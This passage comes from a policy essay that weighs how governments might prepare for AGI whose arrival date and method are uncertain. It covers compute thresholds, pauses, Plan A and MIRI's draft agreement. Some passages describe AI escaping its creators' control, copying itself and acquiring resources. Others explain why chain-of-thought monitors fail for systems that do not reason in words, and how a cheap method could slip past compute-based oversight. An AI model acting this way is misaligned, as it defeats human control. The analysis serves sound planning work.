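This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that today's work attracts more people and keeps growing. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that later AGI had received three times as much as early AGI, which made work on early AGI 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on later AGI. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that early AGI deserved more attention than it was getting.

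The inputs were very uncertain. The five estimates of r_L / r_S ranged from 1.4 to 30, which by itself moves the first result from about 0.5 to 10. The inputs are also eleven years old. AGI before 2035 looks much more likely than it did in 2015, which favours early work. But far more people now work on AI safety, which makes each additional person's work less valuable.

The possibility of a breakthrough affects n most. Cotton-Barratt expected people to have a better idea of what would be useful if AI was close. But if AGI comes soon from a method nobody has invented yet, much of today's work may not fit it. If n_S / n_L is 0.5, the lowest of the researchers' estimates, the first model gives 1.1, and the preference for preparing for early AGI almost disappears. His argument is therefore strongest for work that would help with any kind of system.

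A commenter on the forum version of *Allocating risk mitigation across time* raised the possibility that there will be unambiguous signs on the way to superhuman AI, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil takes seriously. If so, researchers could switch to urgent work when they saw one. As with the government's testing team, this would help only with work they could finish in the time remaining.

### Objections that could rule out preparing

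The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases for RAND. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent downside of preparing early is that a country trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than necessary, though it can use both in the meantime.

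However, money that a government spends on preparing for AGI cannot go to present problems. Suppose that spending the testing team's $200 million on treating a known disease would produce $500 million in benefits. Funding the team would then be the wrong choice, even though its expected benefit of $240 million exceeds its cost. This objection can rule out any preparation, but only if someone can name the better use and show that the money would actually go there.

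Sarma and colleagues also point out that the harm from preparing too little is easier to see than the harm from too much caution. After a disaster, everyone can see that a government failed to prepare. The harm from too much caution is spread over many people and years, and nobody can count the inventions it prevented. Planners may therefore think the case for preparing is stronger than it is.

A more fundamental objection is that a large enough disaster could justify almost any spending. If L includes the whole future of humanity, p × L × s can be enormous even when p is one in a billion. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations often greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. One mistake is to ignore the other dangers humanity faces. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each century, it can expect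 another 999 centuries, but with an 80% chance it can expect only four. Preventing one particular catastrophe now would save about 1/250 as many centuries in the second case.

This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on tiny probabilities and unlimited losses. It does not affect the case for the testing team, which assumed an 8% probability and a loss of $1 trillion. The test also does not justify unlimited spending, provided planners apply it to each additional sum. A second $200 million would presumably achieve less than the first. If it averted only another 0.1% of the loss, its expected benefit would be at most $80 million, and the government should stop after the first $200 million.

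Bouchard raises a different objection that would undermine the whole calculation. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that predicting the content of a future discovery amounts to making it. Bouchard concludes that guessing probabilities about new science is nearly pointless, and calls it extremely imprudent to plan one's entire life around speculative scenarios.

Deutsch's point is persuasive about the content of discoveries. Nobody in 2015 could have described the transformer in detail without inventing it. But even without knowing what a field will discover, one can estimate, perhaps only roughly, how often it makes discoveries. A government also has to judge the odds, even if it doesn't state them. With a four-year lead time, the testing team breaks even at a probability of about 7%, so a government that rejects it because AGI is too unlikely is betting that the probability is lower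 than that. If the probability is unknowable, the government can't know that it is below 7%.

The advice about planning one's life is reasonable, but it is an objection only to making very large sacrifices. Byrnes answers that he hasn't planned his life around AGI arriving before 2032, and that his research does not depend on the date.

### Objections to particular preparations

Deutsch's argument is a much stronger objection to plans that depend on how the new method will work. Suppose the government's testing team would be useful only if AGI were an LLM, and the chance of that is 50%. The team's expected benefit falls from $240 million to $120 million, which no longer justifies its cost, though a team with broader skills might still be worth funding.

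Rules are especially easy to design for the wrong technology. A rule that covered training runs above 10^25 calculations would miss Byrnes's brain-like AGI, at 2 × 10^22, by a factor of 500. It might even encourage developers to switch to the new method to avoid the rule.

Premature rules could also help the largest companies. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half. Sarma and colleagues warn that such costs favour established firms, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few of them. Badly designed restrictions might also stop people from using current AI tools for defence, for example to find security flaws before attackers do.

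These are strong objections to writing detailed rules for AGI now, but much weaker objections to learning how to test AI systems or hiring people who understand them, since neither requires a start-up to do anything. A government with such people is also less likely to write bad rules later.

False alarms are a problem for any preparation that relies on public concern. If AGI has an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, it most likely won't, and many people will then say the planners were foolish. Cotton-Barratt notes that an event with a 1% chance will usually seem, in retrospect, to have had almost no chance. He worried that a large effort that seemed confident of early AI would look silly when the AI didn't appear, and would make it harder to get attention for later scenarios. Bouchard points to earlier predictions that didn't come true, such as Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would automate radiology.

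But an unused plan is not evidence of bad planning. If a government prepares for ten unrelated events, each with an 8% chance, the chance that at least one will happen is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

A government that plans for many unlikely events will probably need at least one of the plans, even if it was right to think each event unlikely. Preparing endangers public trust mainly when officials present an unlikely event as expected, or when the preparations impose large costs on people. Officials can reduce this risk by stating the probability when they ask for money. If the event doesn't happen, a small testing team that moves on to other work will hardly damage trust, but having closed an industry because of the prediction could damage it for decades.

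### If institutions set the pace

Some researchers accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that this alone would transform society quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving fast but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

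Medicine is their main example in the newer essay. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat them as permanent. They would ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

If they are right, AGI would cause less disruption in its first few years, and governments would have longer to respond. That lowers the expected loss from being unprepared on the first day. But the same slowness makes preparations take longer, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives this as a reason to start early. In 2020, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the US regulator must announce such meetings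 at least 15 days ahead. If technology sped up tenfold and institutions did not, ten times as much would change during each such delay. Agreements to share power after AGI may be possible only before it arrives, while nobody knows who will have the most power.

Slow institutions also delay benefits more than harms. A company needs approval before it can sell a new drug, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not. The argument of Kapoor and his co-authors is therefore a better reason to expect slow economic change than to expect every danger to grow slowly.

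Kapoor and colleagues do not themselves recommend waiting. They want serious reforms of institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case the safeguards in one company's models cannot protect everyone.

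A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against an attack by an LLM, by some new kind of AI or by a person. It is also better protected against an ordinary power cut. To include such benefits, one can add a term b for what a preparation is worth even if AGI never arrives:

p × L × s + b > C

Suppose a resilience programme costs $200 million, takes four years, and would avert as much of the loss from AGI as the testing team would. Someone who thinks AGI has only a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 would value that protection at $30 million. If the programme also saved $180 million by limiting damage from ordinary accidents and attacks, its total benefit would be $210 million, so even this person should support it.

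## Which preparations hold for a breakthrough of any size

Some preparations, such as making hospitals more resilient, help no matter how AGI works or when it arrives. Others help only if AGI takes a particular form or arrives within a certain period. Sarma and colleagues sort preparations roughly this way in their RAND report, and planners can use the distinction without knowing whether AGI still requires a breakthrough.

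### Robust measures, contingent measures and triggers

Sarma and colleagues call a measure robust if it is worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050, or through a paradigm unlike today's. For governments, they recommend measures that don't depend on any one AI architecture: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capabilities, and forums for international coordination.

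A contingent measure makes sense only under certain conditions. Planners who set strict safety requirements for the next few years are assuming that AGI is close, while those who take a wait-and-see approach to jobs are assuming that it is not. Sarma and colleagues accept such measures as long as planners state their assumptions and reconsider them when new evidence appears.

Different preparations should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what models can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. For the same reason, evaluators need access before release. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses and changes in wages. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because it takes years to pay off and is expensive to stop and restart.

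The report gives two examples of triggers, either of which would be a reason to revise a plan that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

But Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such events as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when a system crosses them, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

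This is a good reason not to choose the response in advance, but a weaker reason not to commit to a review. A government could commit to meeting within 30 days of a trigger and publishing whatever it decides. Without that commitment, it could use a dispute over what the threshold means as an excuse to do nothing.

### Whether AI has already met the triggers

By METR's measure, a leading model in February 2026 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take an expert 14.5 hours. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about two and a half more doublings, which would happen by December if the figure doubled every four months. In June, METR could no longer put an upper bound on the software abilities of Claude Mythos 5, though it doubted that the model could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. AI may therefore have met the first trigger if success half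 the time is enough, but there is no good evidence that it can do such tasks reliably, if the trigger requires that.

The AI Futures Project thinks METR's measurements are flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time to automate coding, but in the spring he lowered that to one-year tasks. By that standard, a system that could handle projects of a few weeks would still be far from automating a programmer's job.

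The second trigger depends on what "half of AI research" means. If AI multiplies a researcher's output by x, one can credit it with a share of

1 − 1/x

The people METR surveyed in May thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which gives a share of 29% to 50%. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which gives 92%. Even at 92%, people might account for most of a project's time, as in the earlier example where AI did 90% of the work.

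In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added that AI still could not build its own successor without human involvement, but might be able to soon. A government that had adopted RAND's triggers would have good reason to hold the review now, even without proof that AI had met either one.

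Sarma and colleagues also list five areas to watch: novel reasoning, the automation of AI research, economic value, investment in compute, and capabilities that affect national security. Their assessment of novel reasoning is already out of date. In early 2026 they described models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, but the best systems now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath's hardest tier. They also thought models had little ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas. A comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* cites two newer tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software.

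Investment and economic value are useful signs of progress with current methods, but they would reveal almost nothing about a small group with a cheap new method until its system was already in use.

### Nine preparations in four cases

The entries below are judgements made on the assumption that each preparation is ready before AGI arrives. Being ready in time is easiest for an advance that comes with a year or more of warning, and hardest for a method that needs little compute and might come with no warning.

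| Preparation | Nothing is missing | An addition to present models | A new method that needs vast compute | A new method that needs little compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Helps | Helps if evaluators keep retesting | Helps, with new tests | Misses developers nobody knows about |
| Emergency response | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, but there may be no data centre to shut down |
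| Security of model weights | Helps | Helps less, because rivals may need only the idea | Helps | Helps little |
| Security of research ideas | Helps somewhat | Important | Less urgent, because few could use the idea | Most important, but hardest to maintain |
| Rules set by training compute | Help | Mostly help | Help | Fail |
| A pause by one company | Brief delay | Little delay if research continues | Helps only if that company has the method | Almost no effect |
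| Safety research on LLMs | Helps | Mostly carries over | May not carry over | May not carry over |
| Safety research for any system | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the developer uses it |
| Economic shock absorbers | Help | Help, but demand could rise quickly | Help | Help, but demand could rise very quickly |

### Testing and emergency response

Independent evaluation works best when a few large companies build the most capable systems, because a government can require those companies to grant access. A different kind of system would need different tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions that change every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and secret tests under strict access controls. A fixed set of questions would probably be useless within two years even without a new paradigm, but an organisation that can keep producing such tests could adapt to one.

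If a model kept learning after its release, evaluators would need to test it repeatedly or work inside the company. Amodei wants a law requiring leading companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could learn of a new method while the company was still using it only internally.

This arrangement would fail if AGI were cheap to train. A team that can examine 20 systems a year could cover all the leading companies, but not the tens of thousands of groups that Steven Byrnes thinks could afford to train a brain-like AGI.

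Emergency response depends less on who built the system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes two ways AI could cause a disaster as bad as a major natural one. It could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could escape its creators' control, copy itself and acquire resources. Doctors would treat victims of an engineered epidemic the same way whether the attackers had used an LLM or something else. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* points out that responders need tools and plans developed long before the crisis.

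Stopping an escaped system is harder to plan for because the method depends on how much hardware the system needs. If it needs a large data centre, someone can cut the power, but if a copy runs on one gaming chip, as Byrnes expects, officials would have to find every chip.

Some threats may also have no good defence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give biological weapons as a possible example, because attacking may be cheap and defending infeasibly difficult. They also expect a period when AI can break into important computer systems that nobody has yet used AI to secure. Emergency response is still robust, but it reduces the damage from a disaster rather than preventing one.

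### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without training it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing the transfer. The idea behind a new training method might fit in an email or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs.

If present methods are enough for AGI, the weights are the main thing to protect, because rivals already know most of the methods and training is expensive. If AGI needs an addition to LLMs, a rival could steal the idea and apply it to a strong model of its own. A method that needs vast compute would be useful only to the few organisations with enough chips. But by Byrnes's figures, training a brain-like AGI would cost about $13,000, so a thief who knew the method could train one and would hardly need the weights.

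In that last case, secrecy would matter most and be hardest to maintain. The discoverers might be a university group that publishes everything it finds, and other researchers could have the same idea independently. A university or funder can still settle in advance who should decide whether to publish a dangerous result. This takes very little effort and requires no knowledge of the method.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot look for faults in a method they have not seen, and a company that kept a breakthrough to itself could gain a large lead over everyone else.

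### Rules set by training compute

Training compute is convenient for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and requires their developers to report critical safety incidents.

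Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much lower limits in a draft international agreement, but these limits are not law anywhere. The last column compares each threshold with Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 calculations for a brain-like AGI.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect above the threshold | Byrnes's brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reporting and transparency duties | 5,000 times too small |
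| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for models with systemic risk | 500 times too small |
| MIRI's proposed ban | 10^24 | No training allowed | 50 times too small |
| MIRI's proposed monitoring | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | Twice the threshold |

These laws would cover AGI if a company trained it with present methods or with a new method that needs vast compute. Coverage is less certain if a group downloads a strong model and turns it into AGI by adding a new ability with comparatively little training. Whether a law applied would then depend on how it counted the original developer's compute.

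Ordinary progress also weakens any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 calculations today would need 10^24 in about four years. At MIRI's more recent guess of a 20-fold fall each year, the same drop would take only a year and a half.

Lowering the threshold far enough to catch every method that uses little compute would put many harmless projects under regulation. A rule could instead add a second test based on what a model can do. The EU law already allows the European Commission to classify a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk if it has capabilities or impact comparable to those of models above the threshold. This would in principle cover an AGI trained with little compute, but only after officials learned that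 it existed.

### Pauses by one company

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

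The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the project's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it has learned when pretraining starts.

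A six-week pause in pretraining would slow capabilities most if the next advance depends on a larger or better pretraining run. If the missing step is a new training stage, researchers can keep looking for it with existing models, and the pause might not slow them at all. The company would still gain time to improve security and alignment. But better alignment for an LLM may not help with a different kind of system, and the pause would not stop another group from finding one.

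Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests a law could require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that companies apply the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
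|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day period by 126. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90.

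A waiting period works by slowing the use of AI to improve AI. It would not delay a breakthrough that people made with older tools. It would also need rewriting for continual learning, because a model that never stops training has no date from which to count the 14 days.

### Safety research for LLMs and for other systems

Some safety methods depend on features of current models. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, for example, works only if the model reasons in words. It would be of little use with a JEPA system that plans by predicting lists of numbers. An LLM with continual learning might still reason in words, but researchers would have to check that their results about it remained valid as its weights changed.

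Other research carries over more easily. Work on containing an untrusted system can treat the system as a closed box, and limits on its access to money, networks and laboratories do not depend on how it learns. Research on specifying goals can apply to any system that pursues them. Researchers can also study a proposed replacement for LLMs before anyone has made it work, as Byrnes did in his response to Yann LeCun's plan.

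A simple comparison helps in choosing between them. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of useful work by studying LLMs, but only if AGI turns out to be an LLM or an extension of one. More general research would yield 6 units in any case. If q is the chance of an LLM-based AGI, studying LLMs is better when

10q > 6

or when q is above 60%. A funder who puts q at 80% should therefore give the first researcher to LLMs. But each extra person usually adds less than the one before. If so many people already study LLMs that one more would add only 5 units, the general work is better even if AGI is certain to be an LLM. A mixture is therefore more sensible than spending everything on the likeliest design.

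### Economic shock absorbers

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, whatever kind of system replaced them. Sarma and colleagues also recommend retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change employers. They would begin extra help in response to observed job losses, but set up the means of providing it in advance, since the legislation and administration take years.

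A legislature can combine a robust measure with a contingent one by setting up the payment system now and increasing the payments only if enough people lose work. The increase could be automatic. This would be less risky than an automatic security response, because unemployment is easier to measure than AI capability and the legislature can reverse a payment rule.

The preparation could still be too small. A programme with funds to pay one million people $30,000 each per year has an annual budget of $30 billion. If ten million people lost their jobs, it would need $300 billion a year. A sudden increase in job losses is most plausible if a modest addition to present models supplies the last ability needed for many jobs, or if a cheap method spreads quickly.

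Retraining is less robust than income support, because it only helps if there are other jobs. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automates a wide range of cognitive work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

### A European plan and the companies' rehearsals

In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, a lower standard than matching them at all such work. They want the president of the European Commission to commission an AGI Preparedness Report from a lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing. The report would cover how Europe can benefit economically while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions and societies, and strengthen international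 stability.

The proposal depends very little on what the missing step is, because it calls for a plan instead of choosing the measures now. But it assumes there will be time to act on the plan. Negele and colleagues ideally want the report within six months. If the Commission ordered it in January 2027, it would be ready in July, and a testing team that takes four years to build would start work in mid-2031. If AGI needs no breakthrough and arrives in 2028, Europe would have the report but not the team. The Commission could avoid part of this delay by starting robust measures while the experts were still writing.

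Negele and colleagues also worry that Europe lacks strategic awareness of frontier AI and has little leverage over the companies and countries that supply it. This would be a serious weakness if AGI needed vast compute. A method that needed little compute would make Europe's shortage of large data centres less important, and a European university might even find it first. Negele and colleagues would therefore need to plan for a discovery inside Europe as well as for dependence on American companies.

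Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

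These rehearsals mostly assume that no further breakthrough is needed, since present models can already help with cyberattacks. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which one attacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Preparing for more such attacks makes sense whatever happens with AGI. But the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws they might pass after an attack, rather than on practical recovery, such as restoring a hospital's electricity.

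A breakthrough might also cause no public incident at first. A company could discover that an experimental model had learned a month's worth of new skills without forgetting the old ones. Its managers would have to decide whether to stop the experiment, whom to tell and how to protect the idea. If the company had rehearsed only for a cyberattack and a backlash in Congress, they would have to improvise.

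### Plan A and a cheap discovery

Larsen, Dean and colleagues set out Plan A, the AI Futures Project's most ambitious plan, in *AI 2040*. In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, and several countries could reach similar capabilities. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing it, for example with kill switches.

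If AGI needs no further breakthrough, or needs one that takes vast compute, governments could enforce much of this by inspecting data centres, provided they reach the deal in time. The scenario dates the deal to 2029, but the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Larsen and colleagues chose 2029 to make the story concrete and want governments to act soon, so the forecast is a reason to reach a deal earlier rather than to reject the plan.

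If AGI needs an addition to LLMs, openness about the new method would let other researchers check it for dangers and let governments agree to ban it. But every company with a strong model would learn how to use it at the same time, so a ban would have to come quickly.

A method that needs little compute is the hardest case for Plan A. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* gives the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 40 million H100 equivalents, the remaining 1.5% is 600,000. If someone could bring those together, training GPT-4 on them would take about a day, and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would need only 1,000 of them for 14 hours. A forum summary of the 80,000 Hours interview argues that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. That is reasonable if both use similar methods, but a covert project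 with a far more efficient method might keep up.

One defender of the plan replies, in a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that large jumps from new architectures at low compute have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. However, the deal has to last for 11 years. If the chance of such a discovery is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in that time is

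1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 20%

The forecaster Tom Davidson raises a related problem, which *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* describes as "dry tinder". The plan allows companies to build up a lot of compute but bars them from using it to advance capabilities. If the deal failed and the kill switches did not work, they could immediately use all of it to race. A new method discovered during the deal would make this hardware overhang more dangerous. Limiting compute would reduce the danger and might be easier to enforce, but would leave companies with less of it for useful work.

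### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the compute limits and allow no more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help people evade the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

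The proposed agreement limits research as well as compute because compute limits alone would not hold. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and by an estimate cited in the proposal, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance like that could weaken the agreement with little warning, so inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

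If present methods are enough to reach AGI, or a new one needs vast compute, the limits on chips and training would provide most of the protection. An addition to an existing model might need so little training that it would not cross a threshold. Inspectors would then rely on the ban on research, which they would check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

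They state openly that the agreement would not be robust to a successful paradigm other than deep learning, which they expect would need much less compute. Byrnes's figures show how large the gap is. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could train his brain-like AGI in

2 × 10^22 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or 36 days. The run would need approval, because it exceeds 10^22 calculations, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. The people with the relevant skills might also be neuroscientists or mathematicians whom the inspectors had never thought to interview.

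The draft allows members to extend the research limits to another paradigm if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. To do that in time, they would have to recognise the right idea while it still looked unimpressive, and persuade other governments to restrict a field where most work was probably harmless.
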